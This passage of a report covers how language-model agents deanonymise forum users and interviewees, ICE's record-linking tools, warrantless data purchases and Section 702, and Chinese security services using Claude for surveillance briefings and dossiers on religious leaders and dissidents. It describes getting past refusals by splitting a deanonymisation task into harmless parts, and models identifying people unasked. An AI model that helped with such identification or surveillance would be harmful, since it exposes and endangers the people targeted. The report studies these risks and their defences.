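| Reddit users' older comments with their newer ones | 10,000 | 67% | 38% | 0.2% |

The known answers for Hacker News again came from users who had made the link public themselves. For the Reddit tests, the researchers split each user's history in two and treated the halves as separate people. In the last test, they left a year between the halves so the method could not simply match comments about the same news.

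The reasoning step mattered most when errors had to be rare. On the Hacker News data, embeddings alone found 4.4% of people at 99% precision, about a tenth as many as the full method. Lermen and colleagues give no cost per person for the full method, but it is probably cheaper than the agent because the search step eliminates nearly all candidates before an expensive model reads anything.

### How ordinary details narrow the field

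Suppose an invented forum user never gives her name but, over three years, complains about a particular tram line, marks tests on the periodic table, buys two of every school uniform and misses a party for a brass band rehearsal. With made-up but plausible proportions, the field narrows like this:

| Detail | Share of people who fit | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in a city with 400,000 adults | | 400,000 |
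| Teaches in a secondary school | 1 in 100 | 4,000 |
| Teaches chemistry | 1 in 20 | 200 |
| Has twins | 1 in 50 | 4 |
| Plays in a brass band | 1 in 200 | 0.02 |

On average, only 0.02 people in the city would fit all five details by chance, so anyone who does fit them is very likely the writer. None of the details is secret, and a school website and a concert programme might supply most of them.

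The calculation assumes that the details are independent. If the band consisted mostly of the school's science teachers, the last detail would exclude almost nobody. A mistaken inference is worse, because it excludes the right person. For example, someone who infers two children from the two uniforms would be wrong if both were for the same child.

### Why precision falls across a population

As with a database of faces, a larger pool of candidates produces more chance matches. If the teacher had never mentioned the tram, about two people in a country of 40 million adults would fit the other four details. In the Hacker News test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that recall would fall to about 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, with wide margins of error.

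A second problem is that many accounts have no match in the other database. The tests in the table above avoided this, because every person searched for was somewhere in the pool. In general:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match. Of those accounts, the system names a share T correctly and a share M wrongly. F is the share of accounts without a match for which it still names somebody. Suppose an agency runs the system on 10 million accounts, and T is 45% while M and F are each 0.5%.

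| Accounts with a match | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,500,000 | 50,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 450,000 | 50,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 45,000 | 50,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,500 | 50,000 | 8% |

The system is equally good in every row. The number of wrong names stays the same while the number of people it could correctly find shrinks.

An operator can respond by setting a stricter threshold. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method could keep 90% precision and still find 9% of the matchable users even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is uncertain because that precision requires the system to name the wrong person for no more than about one in a million accounts without a match, and the researchers tested only about 5,000 such accounts. They must have seen no errors above the threshold, but a true error rate of 6 in 10,000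 could produce the same result. At that rate, a search of 10 million accounts would return 90 right names and about 6,000 wrong ones.

An investigator trying to identify the person behind one account can check a handful of candidates, but a government trying to name all its anonymous critics would get a list with many wrongly identified people and no easy way to remove them.

### What web browsing adds

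An AI agent on the web can follow a clue to a staff page, a local newspaper or a conference programme without anyone collecting these sources beforehand, so its search isn't limited to the people in a fixed database.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) had a model write 822 fictional interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, then asked other models to name the speakers. The five best configurations correctly identified the speaker in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three open-weight models could name 15% to 28% of the speakers without searching, using public information memorized during training.

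The models were more confident in their answers when they could search. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, gave a confident identification for 39% of the interviews with search and 12% without it. More than 90% of these identifications were correct in both cases. An operator working at large scale can therefore keep the confident answers and discard the rest without having a person read them.

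Finding the right page was the hardest part. When the speaker's name appeared in the search results, the models picked it 91% of the time, but even the best searcher brought up the name for only 53% of the interviews. Professors were the easiest to find because public indexes list their employers and publications. Average recall for confident answers was 51% for professors and 6% for actors, whose film credits are less identifying because many actors share them.

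Once an agent has identified someone, it can also gather more information about them. Paleka and colleagues built an agent that writes a dossier on a person from publicly available online sources. When it answered intrusive questions about volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts, it matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, gives the costs as $16 and nearly $300. A full dossier cost about $100 and averaged 12,800 words. The 89 volunteers who read their dossiers rated them 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy, and the median estimate of how long a person would need to write one was 30 hours.

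The agent worked out one man's street and house number from the name of his family's email domain. It also exposed an affair by comparing the dates of two relationships. About 27% of the readers thought their dossier could seriously harm them or someone close to them. Nico Dekens of ShadowDragon, an intelligence software company, told MIT Technology Review that such agents are "doing what a competent investigator would do".

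At $100 each, dossiers on 10,000 demonstrators would cost $1 million, which makes it affordable to investigate everyone in a crowd this way. Dossiers on 50 million adults would cost $5 billion, which is still too expensive.

### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic removed some identifying details from 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked people how they used AI at work, and published them. These transcripts are a more realistic test than the Hacker News accounts because the participants had not published their identities alongside their words. But for the same reason, nobody outside Anthropic can be certain that an identification is right.

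*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined interviews with 125 scientists, 24 of whom had discussed published work. A model with web search linked six of those 24 to specific publications, taking about four minutes and less than 50 cents per transcript. Some of the publications were dissertations, which have only one author, so each of these matches pointed to one person. Another team searched the same transcripts for identifiable interviews on which to test defences and found 53 (Li, Wen and Li, 2026, *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*).

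| Researchers | Transcripts attempted | Speakers apparently identified |
|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists | 6 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists | 9 |
| Ko and colleagues | Interviews with scientists | 6 |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 |
| Li and colleagues | All 1,250 | 53 |

Tianshi Li, who published the original finding, is an author of three of these works, so the table represents three separate teams. All three succeeded, which is good evidence that the attack works, although the exact counts are less certain. Lermen and colleagues, Ko and colleagues, and Li checked matches by comparing the transcripts with public records. Wen and Li mostly required the same name to come up in at least three of four runs, which excludes random errors but not a mistake the model makes every time.

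The highest count is about 4% of the participants. The consequences for them could be unpleasant, because some scientists had admitted doubts about their technical skills or criticised colleagues, and others may have described using AI in ways that their employers or journals forbid.

Li told Anthropic about the problem one day after the release and suggested withdrawing the data, at least temporarily. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to publication of the raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but left the transcripts online. The script for the workforce interviews had assured participants that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

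### Who is harder to find

Hacker News users who link to their LinkedIn profiles probably reveal more about their work than people who are trying to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may therefore overstate recall. They argue that precision should hold up better, because a well-calibrated system should not guess wrongly more often about ordinary users. This is plausible for users who have a match somewhere, but it does not solve the problem of users who have none.

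Splitting one Reddit account in two creates a different bias. A person with a secret account may discuss other subjects there or deliberately write differently, whereas the two halves of a single account reflect the same habits.

People who post little are much harder to identify. In the film test, the method found 48% of users who had mentioned at least ten of the same films in both places, but only 3% of those who shared only one, both at 90% precision. The comparison of older and newer comments included only people with at least 200 comments over three years or more, so its 67% figure doesn't cover someone who posts twice a year. Ko and colleagues got a similar result with 30 anonymised ChatGPT conversations from their own group. The agent identified one person, and most of the conversations led only to a broad category of people.

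### Limiting access and monitoring models

Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit how quickly anyone can download user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. These measures would hinder a company or a stalker who wants to compare whole forums. They would not protect posts that others have already copied, such as the Reddit comments the researchers took from archives that anyone can download. They would also do little against a government that buys identity data from brokers.

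They also propose that AI developers monitor their models for deanonymisation and train them to refuse it, but they doubt this can work. Deanonymisation involves summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks like ordinary office work. Li got around refusals by dividing the task into harmless-looking parts. An operator could also use an open-weight model, and two of the five best configurations in Wen and Li's tests were open-weight.

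A model may identify someone without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small tables, one anonymous, that had a single person in common. They then asked a harmless question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the person in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. Instructing Claude to protect privacy reduced its rate to 7% and only slightly reduced how often it completed the task. When the user asked Claude to find a named customer, the same instruction cut how often it completed the legitimate part of the work from 99% to 45%.

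Wen and Li tested a privacy instruction on 143 interviews, most of them chosen because several models could identify the speaker. The instruction reduced average accuracy from 75% to 22%, but in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the model had already found it. The instruction would help most where a business runs the model and wants to prevent accidental identification, since an attacker would leave it out.

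### Rewriting text to hide its author

Software that masks names and places leaves most identifying details in the text. When Staab and colleagues ran such a tool on their Reddit comments, GPT-4 still inferred the right location about 55% of the time. Wen and Li masked names in the 143 interviews, and at least one model still identified the speaker in 85% of them. Replacing true details with false ones worked better, lowering average accuracy to 34%, but it made the interviews untrue. Some models' outputs explained the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

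*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) uses the attack as a defence. One model tries to infer the writer's traits, another rewrites the passages that revealed them, and the process repeats. Li and colleagues extended this with AURA, which uses web search to find the risky details in a particular text, masks them, and generates several replacements. It then chooses the version that reveals least or, if versions tie, the one with the most useful content.

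They used three attacking models to test the methods on their 53 identifiable interviews. To measure usefulness, they had another model check how many of 4,758 combinations of facts about the speakers and their views a reader could still recover.

| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar identifiers | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite with a detailed instruction | 23–33 | 97% |
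| One rewrite with a short instruction | 11–18 | 87% |
| Staab and colleagues' repeated rewriting | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Random word changes, weakest setting | 4–10 | 59% |
| Random word changes, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

The random changes come from differential privacy, a technique with a mathematical guarantee. At its strongest setting, nobody could be identified, but nothing useful remained. AURA offers no such guarantee, and a stronger attacker might identify people these three missed.

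An organisation that wants to publish interviews may accept losing a quarter of the information, and it can test the result before release with a model that tries to identify the interviewees. A forum user would have to rewrite every post for years, and one careless comment about a brass band could undo much of the work.

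## Joining government and purchased records about people

Most official records already carry a name, but an agency that wants to combine them must work out which ones belong to the same person, a task called entity linking. One woman may appear as María Fernanda López Ruiz in her visa file, Maria Lopez in a health database and M. F. Ruiz on an electricity bill, while two of her neighbours are also named Maria Lopez. In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relies on entity linking to find people to deport, using software from Palantir, a company that builds data platforms for governments and armies.

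### How programs link records

A linking program first standardises the records. It converts names to one alphabet, splits them into parts, and puts "14 Elm St., Apt 2" and "Apartment 2, 14 Elm Street" in the same format.

The program then chooses which pairs of records to compare. Comparing every record in a database of 20 million people with every record in one of 80 million would take 1.6 quadrillion comparisons. If the program compares only people with the same date of birth, and there are about 20,000 possible dates, the number falls to about 80 billion. A typing error in a date would make the program miss a true match, so programs usually make several passes, such as a second one that compares people with the same surname and postcode.

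The standard way of scoring each pair goes back to two Canadian government statisticians, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, who published it in 1969. For every field on which two records agree, the program adds a weight:

weight = log₂(m ÷ u)

Here m is the chance that two records of the same person agree on a field, and u is the chance that records of two different people do. Fields that disagree lower the score. Suppose m is 0.95 for the date of birth and 0.9 for each of the two names, one stranger in 20,000 shares the date, and one in 100 shares each name. Agreement on the date adds 14.2 points and agreement on each name adds 6.5, for a total of 27.2. Each point doubles the odds of a true match. The odds are 1 in 80 million for a record picked at random, so it takes 26.3 points to reach even odds. At 27.2 points, the chance that the two records describe the same woman is only about 66%.

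If only one person in 100,000 had her surname, the chance would exceed 99.9%. False links therefore mostly affect people with common names, and they will be much more frequent than the overall error rate suggests in a community where many families share a few surnames.

Finally, the program merges all records connected by any chain of links. In this invented example, the first record belongs to one Maria Lopez, and the other three belong to a different Maria Lopez, who is an American citizen.

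| Record | Name | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expired visa | Maria Lopez, born 12 March 1985 | Old address in another city |
| 2. Health insurance | Maria Lopez, born 12 March 1985 | 14 Elm Street, phone ending 0173 |
| 3. Electricity account | M. Lopez | 14 Elm Street, phone ending 0173 |
| 4. Bakery payroll | M. Lopez | Phone ending 0173 |

The program wrongly links records 1 and 2, then correctly links 2 with 3 and 3 with 4. The merged file describes a woman with an expired visa who lives on Elm Street and works at a bakery. Only one of the three links is false, but it attaches the visa to the citizen's home, phone and job. Later records about the citizen will seem to confirm the file. A false link does more damage when the files are larger. One false link between a file of five records and a file of eight wrongly joins 40 pairs of records.

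### What language models add

A language model can extract details for linking records, even from free text. If a police note mentions that a man "stays with his sister above the laundromat on Fifth", a model can extract a relative and a probable address. It can do this in many languages, and it lets an officer ask questions in plain words instead of a query language.

A model cannot supply facts that the records lack. If nothing in the records distinguishes two women with the same name and birthday, a model can only guess, and its guess may read more fluently than a numerical score. A model could also score the pairs of records itself. At 200 tokens a pair and $0.10 per million tokens, reading 80 billion pairs would cost about $1.6 million. A government could afford that, but the older formula costs far less, and an auditor can recompute its result. Models are therefore most useful for extracting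 details before the records are linked and for answering questions afterward.

### ImmigrationOS

Palantir has supplied ICE with software since 2013, according to the American Immigration Council's *ICE to Use ImmigrationOS by Palantir*. The main product is Investigative Case Management, which holds case files and searches other agencies' systems. *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign* (Feng and Stanley, 2026) lists what a search can return, including a person's schooling, relatives, employers, phone records and biometric traits. The sources include the FBI and the system that tracks foreign students. Agents also upload files from phones they seize at the border or during arrests.

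In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay Palantir $30 million to extend this system into ImmigrationOS. According to the contract documents, ImmigrationOS is meant to select people to arrest, track who leaves the country or overstays a visa, and manage each case through to deportation. ICE asked for "complete target analysis of known populations" in a procurement record quoted in 404 Media's *ICE Just Paid Palantir Tens of Millions*. TechSpot's *The US just got an AI layer for immigration* describes software that standardises names and addresses and reconciles identities across incomplete data, which is entity linking. Palantir was due to deliver a prototype in September 2025, and the contract runs until September 2027.

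These documents show what ICE ordered, but not how the software ranks people or how often it combines different people's records by mistake. Feng and Stanley, who work for the ACLU, say only that the software is "possibly using AI".

### ELITE

More is known about ELITE, short for Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement, because journalists obtained its user guide. 404 Media's *ELITE* also drew on procurement records and an ICE official's sworn testimony. The app shows possible deportation targets on a map. When an officer selects one, it displays the person's name, photograph, date of birth, immigration number and address, along with a confidence score for the address.

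The guide gives sample scores of 98.95 and 77.25 out of 100. The scores depend on the address's source and how recent it is, according to passages quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither factor measures whether the address belongs to the right person. In the invented example, 14 Elm Street could score highly because it came from a recent insurance record.

Fortune (2026) reports that ELITE takes addresses from immigration files and from the Department of Health and Human Services, including data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It also takes them from CLEAR, a commercial database owned by Thomson Reuters. Most people in these collections are not suspected of anything, so ELITE fits the definition of mass surveillance even when officers use it to look for one person.

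Officers also use ELITE to choose which areas to target. ICE agents testified that its map shows how many people in an area have an "immigration nexus", meaning any past dealings with an immigration agency. This includes naturalised citizens, so a high number may include many people ICE could not lawfully deport. In October 2025, after ELITE flagged a neighbourhood in Woodburn, Oregon, agents detained about 36 people there, according to IBTimes UK. One was the woman for whom Mobile Fortify returned two wrong names. A judge found that ICE had made many arrests in Oregon that month "with little regard for conducting lawful arrests".

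The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) describes ELITE as a more modest tool. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the department's January 2026 inventory of AI systems lists ELITE as using generative AI to help officers extract information from criminal records and warrants. DHS exempted it from the stricter checks for "high-impact" AI, arguing that it outputs only standardised addresses and that these are not the main basis for any decision with significant effects.

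The inventory and the user guide may both be accurate, since a language model can extract an address and conventional mapping software can then show it to an officer deciding where to go. But the exemption is then hard to defend, because the extracted address determines whose home the officers visit. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) adds that more than 80% of the inventory's risk management fields appear to be empty.

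Matthew Elliston, an ICE official, said at a trade show in Phoenix that Palantir's technology had raised ICE's success rate in locating targets from about 27% to nearly 80% and cut hours of research to 10 or 15 minutes, according to the Latin Times. The technology combined 30 to 40 datasets. 404 Media's *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones* also takes its headline figure from his remarks, which people in the audience relayed. Nobody has published how ICE measured success. Even at 80%, one search in five would fail, and some of those failures may bring officers to a stranger's home. The figure of 20 million exceeds the Pew Research Center's estimate of 14 million unauthorised immigrants in 2023, so the list probably includes many people with a legal right to stay.

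### Tips and social media

ICE uses commercial language models most directly for reading tips from the public. A Palantir system summarises and categorises the tips, and translates those in other languages. According to the inventory, the models were not trained on agency data. A shop could use the same models to sort customer complaints. A summary can leave out the most important detail, such as a hint that the informant is the suspect's former husband.

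The clearest evidence on social media concerns Customs and Border Protection, ICE's sister agency, which has a tool from a firm called NexusXplore that searches many sites at once, translates posts and recognises objects in pictures. Analysts use it to find more of a person's accounts, phone numbers and email addresses, then compare them with government records to look for "derogatory information". The inventory describes the results as possible matches for an analyst to review.

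ICE has considered having contractors monitor social media continuously, perhaps with software from ShadowDragon, Clearview AI and Palantir, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of the plan. ICE published the plan to gauge contractors' interest, so it doesn't prove a purchase. Privacy International cites press reports that the government used AI in early 2025 to review foreign students' social media accounts under a visa programme called "Catch and Revoke".

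| Function | Technology | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Searching case files across agencies | Conventional database software | Contracts, a DHS privacy assessment |
| Reconciling identities and ranking people in ImmigrationOS | Entity linking; role of AI unclear | Contracts describing what ICE ordered |
| Extracting addresses from warrants for ELITE | Generative AI | DHS inventory |
| ELITE's map, personal files and address scores | Apparently conventional software | Leaked user guide |
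| Choosing neighbourhoods to raid | Officers using ELITE's map | Sworn testimony; DHS plays down the tool's role |
| Sorting and translating tips | Commercial language models | DHS inventory |
| Searching social media with NexusXplore | Translation and image recognition | DHS inventory |
| Continuous social media monitoring by contractors | Several products named | A planning document |
| Finding nearly 80% of targets | Not specified | An official's remarks at a trade show |

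### Location data without a warrant

ICE can demand some records, but it and other agencies can also buy them. Many phone apps contain advertising code that reports the phone's location and a device identifier. When an app has space for an advertisement, it may send these details to dozens of companies that bid for the space, and losing bidders can keep them. Brokers collect and sell these reports. Someone with an address database can usually identify the owner of a phone that spends every night at one house and every weekday at one school, even though the identifier is not a name.

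US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, according to a 2020 report cited by Just Security. Several branches of the US military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day.

The government would have needed a warrant to demand similar location records from a phone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records, almost 13,000 points, without showing probable cause. The Supreme Court held that even seven days of such records require a warrant. Courts had generally reasoned that people give up their privacy in whatever they hand to a company, but Chief Justice Roberts considered a record of someone's movements over years too revealing for that rule to apply.

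Lawyers call the underlying argument the mosaic theory. One visit to a pharmacy reveals little, but visits to a pharmacy, a clinic, a baby shop and a divorce lawyer within a month reveal a lot, even though any passer-by could have seen each one. The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected that the theory gives police no workable limit, because nobody can say which additional fact turns a series of lawful observations into a search. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court avoided part of this difficulty by extending protection to short periods, reasoning that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally can be revealing.

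In both cases the government had compelled a company to hand over data. Agencies maintain that they don't need a warrant when a company sells data voluntarily. This argument makes sense if warrants are meant to protect companies from coercion, but it does nothing to protect the people whose location data is sold. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate never took it up, and similar legislation is pending.

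The remaining limits are mostly internal policies. Under a 2024 framework, intelligence agencies are meant to protect "sensitive" purchased data, but each agency decides what counts as a "substantial" volume of Americans' information and which protections to apply. In June 2026, the Trump administration revoked its predecessor's rules for AI in national security. The replacement requires agencies to respect civil liberties but doesn't specify how.

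Such rules assume that somebody examines one dataset or one person at a time. An analyst who needs half an hour to trace a phone to its owner can trace 16 in a working day, and a supervisor can read 16 written justifications. Software can trace every phone that entered a mosque last year in one operation, with one justification. The supervisor still approves every request, as the rule requires, but no longer considers whether there is a reason to look at each person.

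### Communications collected under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the procedures once a year, but not individual targets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, reported 349,823 targets in 2025, 20% more than the year before (*Annual Statistical Transparency Report*, 2026). When a target wrote to someone in the United States, the agencies collected that message too. They have never published an estimate of how many Americans' messages they hold.

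The FBI and other agencies can search this material for Americans without a warrant. Official figures show that the FBI's searches fell by 94%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, and the agencies present this as proof that internal controls work. But according to the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter rules, Justice Department officials learned in August 2024 that the FBI had a "filtering" tool and that nobody counted the searches for Americans made with it. Part of the official decline may therefore reflect a change in what the FBI recorded.

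The filtering tool is also the best evidence that software can bypass a rule about searches, though nobody has shown that it contained a language model. The American Prospect (2026), citing a New York Times report, says that in March 2026 the court objected again to tools that help analysts process raw messages. Senator Ron Wyden, who has read the opinion, which remains secret, told colleagues that it describes "serious abuses".

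Language models could also weaken the rule that agencies must generally delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years unless a senior official finds that it has intelligence value. Analysts never had time to read most of this information, so the deadline protected people whose records nobody had examined. Just Security warns that a model could read everything and write a justification for keeping each item, which the official could then sign in bulk.

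Intelligence reports also usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1". An official who wants the name must ask for it, and the agency records the request. In 2025 the NSA revealed 24,487 American identities in response to such requests. If a model worked out who USP1 was from the rest of the report, as models did with the anonymised Anthropic interviews, there would be no request to record. Whether agencies use models this way is unknown, because any court analysis of the subject is classified.

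A warrant rule might not solve this. One proposal in Congress would require a warrant to search Section 702 data with terms that identify an American, but a search by meaning can work without such terms. To cover those searches, the law would also have to regulate which results analysts may see.

### The lapse in June 2026

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection did not stop. Existing orders remain valid until they expire, and companies must still obey them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court approved the last annual certification on 17 March, so agencies can continue collecting until 17 March 2027. After that, they would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which would hardly be practical for 350,000 people. Two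 senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order could leave the surveillance with less court supervision than it had under the statute.

In November, the heads of the intelligence services and the attorney general asked Congress to restore Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Some members of both parties want to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Demand Progress, the ACLU and other groups oppose this because they expect the next Congress to be more willing to require warrants and restrict data purchases. Negotiators had not reached an agreement by 18 November, and the law was still awaiting renewal in early December, according to *The restoration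 of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

Courts disagree on whether the Constitution already requires a warrant. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, a federal judge in New York ruled in December 2024 that searches for Americans need a warrant unless an exception applies, but the surveillance court has rejected that view. Neither position would help foreigners abroad, and the proposed warrant rule does not cover them.

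### Fraud, trafficking and the reuse of health records

Agencies have good reasons to join records. A program that matches death certificates with pension rolls can stop payments to people who have died. President Trump cited waste and fraud in March 2025 when he ordered agencies to share more data. A trafficker who uses four names and six phones may look like ten minor suspects until somebody links the files. Since April 2025, the surveillance court has allowed agencies to use Section 702 against international drug trafficking. Michigan Public (2026) reports the government's claim that Section 702 material contributes to over 60% of the president's daily briefing. This figure shows how widely analysts use the material, but it doesn't measure how much they would lose if they needed a warrant to search it for information about Americans.

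Faster linking also helps officers who already have a lawful reason to find someone. If Elliston's figures are right, these officers now visit fewer wrong addresses. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, denies that his company is building a database that can be used for surveillance, and the company argues that its software can restrict what each official sees. Such restrictions can stop a clerk from looking people up out of curiosity, but ICE decides what each of its officers may see.

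The critics' best argument is that people gave their information for a different purpose. A pension office that wrongly matches a death certificate can restore the payments, but someone who gave Medicaid an address in order to see a doctor may meet armed officers at that address, and can't correct an error in a file they have never seen. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) asked a federal judge in 2025 to stop the government from using Medicaid data for deportations. Georgetown University researchers cited by Hendrix found that fear of ICE discourages people from enrolling in healthcare, reporting crimes and even connecting electricity. That also makes the records less complete, because the people ICE most wants to find have the strongest reason to stay out of them.

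Feng and Stanley distinguish general tools from custom ones. They write that nobody would blame Microsoft if border officers kept an Excel spreadsheet, but Palantir tailored its software to the deportation campaign. The companies whose language models sort ICE's tips fall between the two, because they supply a general product that does more of an analyst's work than a spreadsheet does.

### British intelligence agencies

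In Britain, outsiders know much less about which tools the intelligence agencies use. Privacy International concluded in November 2026 that they appear to use AI to make sense of large amounts of public and private data. It thinks the systems can probably analyse sentiment, map relationships, track movements and identify targets, but the evidence is thin. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, wrote that they used AI for everything "from summarisation to ideation", but did not say whose data they used it on. The British government has given a fund for security technology an extra £330 million over four years, some of which may go to AI.

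British law is stricter than American law in one respect. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency needs a warrant to keep and examine a large dataset if most of the people in it are of no intelligence interest, even when the agency bought the data. A minister issues the warrant, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. Parliament loosened the rules in 2024 for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. The warrants are also secret, and Privacy International complains that the government exempts the agencies from many of the rules it applies to others.

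The DHS inventory lists only unclassified systems, so American spy agencies' systems also remain secret. Journalists could still compare the inventory's description of ELITE with the leaked guide, and the comparison showed how little of the tool DHS had described. British agencies publish nothing similar, so journalists would have no official description to compare with a leak about their software.

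## Chatbots as analysts for state security services

British and American intelligence agencies say little about how they use language models. More is known about China's security services, because some of their employees and contractors apparently used Claude and ChatGPT, whose developers could read what they typed. Most wanted ordinary office help, such as summarising posts, translating articles, sorting people into categories and filling in templates. The models refused some of these requests and carried out others.

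### From a press review to a security briefing

Many companies have someone read the morning's news and write a summary for management. A language model can do most of this job. It translates articles if necessary, scores them for relevance, summarises the ones that score highly and puts the summaries under the usual headings. Someone has to write the instructions once, including what counts as relevant and which terms the company prefers, and then a script can send the model new articles every morning.

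In 2026, a contractor in China used Claude to monitor news and social media, probably for government clients, according to Anthropic. The system processed from 15 to more than 30 foreign news articles a day, along with material from Weibo, X, YouTube, Telegram and Facebook. The contractor instructed Claude to act as a "senior emergency public opinion analyst" serving the Chinese government. Claude scored each item by political sensitivity, rewrote it in approved language and formatted the result as a restricted briefing for officials. It changed "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities" and put phrases such as "human rights violations" in scare quotes.

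These briefings listed dissidents, ethnic minorities, religious organisations, and labour and student activists as threats to stability, and some recommended enforcement measures that only a state could carry out. This goes beyond a government reading foreign newspapers, which is not surveillance.

An analyst who spent 15 minutes on each article could process the thirty daily articles in seven and a half hours, so Claude replaced roughly one person on this task. Anthropic saw no new capability in the case and found it notable for how routine it was. The contractor had Claude write an operating manual, kept successive versions of it, and generated the briefings with very little human involvement. This suggests that the contractor was doing more than trying out a chatbot.

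### Dossiers on religious leaders

Another group of accounts in China used a chatbot to research religious leaders, much as a salesperson preparing for a meeting might ask for a client's career, recent projects and a topic to start the conversation. Their template had sections for the person's activities related to China, any scandals, and their *zhuashou*, or "grab handle". The Communist Party's United Front Work Department, which tries to win over or pressure groups outside the party, uses this word for leverage over someone.

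The operator gave Claude material in several languages from Chinese platforms, such as WeChat and Douyin, and foreign ones, such as LinkedIn and Facebook. Claude translated and summarised it, then drafted Chinese-language personnel files, reports on leads and daily digests. The files recorded birth dates, birthplaces, immigration dates and social media accounts. The operator also collected floor plans and pictures of religious buildings.

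Anthropic lists senior Catholic cardinals across Asia among the targets, as well as the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist groups, the Tibetan administration in exile, and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Some were private citizens, including an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. Opening files on teachers and practitioners because of their religion means monitoring a group without individual suspicion, even if a file on one cardinal might look like targeted surveillance.

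The prompts also fixed some of the conclusions in advance. They instructed Claude to take "China's standpoint", to describe the Tibetan administration as illegal and separatist, and to apply the state's label "evil cult" to Falun Gong. A standard template can distort a file less obviously. If the template has a section for scandals, a model may fill it with a weak rumour instead of leaving it blank, and an official who reads only the finished file cannot easily tell that the claim is poorly supported.

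### Police briefings and a list of ten citizens

Chinese officials use the term "stability maintenance" for suppressing unrest and dissent. Anthropic banned three linked sets of users who used Claude for this work, and believes they belonged to a city's cyber police, a police academy and a local state security bureau.

The cyber police unit had the most automated system. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with saved instructions for repeating tasks. The agent collected posts through a web browser, queried a government surveillance database and sent supervisors daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. One account it followed was "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", which republishes protest footage and censored news from inside China. This is more serious than a press review because the agent could combine public posts with records that only the state holds.

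In response to a single prompt by the user from the police academy, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for what Chinese security officials call "control". It assigned them to categories such as coercive questioning, close monitoring of their movements and communications, and "petition interdiction", which means stopping people before they can take a complaint to higher authorities. Chinese citizens have a formal right to make such complaints, but local officials often try to stop them from doing so.

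Anthropic does not say whether the ten names were already in the user's material or whether the police acted on the list. It calls the user a student in one passage and a police academic in another. The list may therefore have been an exercise rather than an order, but it could still harm the people it names.

The state security bureau used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents and civil society organisations abroad. Its software collected new material from a fixed list of websites, and Claude put this material into government templates that described Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism and major human rights organisations as hostile forces. The bureau also asked for the starting point, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for details of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey and film screenings linked to the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights conference. Organisers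 often publish such details so that people can attend, but an agent could use them to photograph attendees. Anthropic considers this request the most serious part of the case, though it reports no operation at any of the venues.

Someone at the bureau turned the procedure into a manual that colleagues with no experience of language models could follow. It included a prompt that told Claude to play an intelligence analyst serving the state. Anthropic saw the manual because Claude helped to write it, but that doesn't show how many people used it.

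### The attempt to recruit informants in Syria

In Syria, a user in China went beyond writing reports and had Claude help with conversations with potential informants. The user wanted information about ethnic Uyghurs who had joined the new Syrian army, in units that China classifies as terrorist. Separate software first copied messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude then worked through the copied messages:

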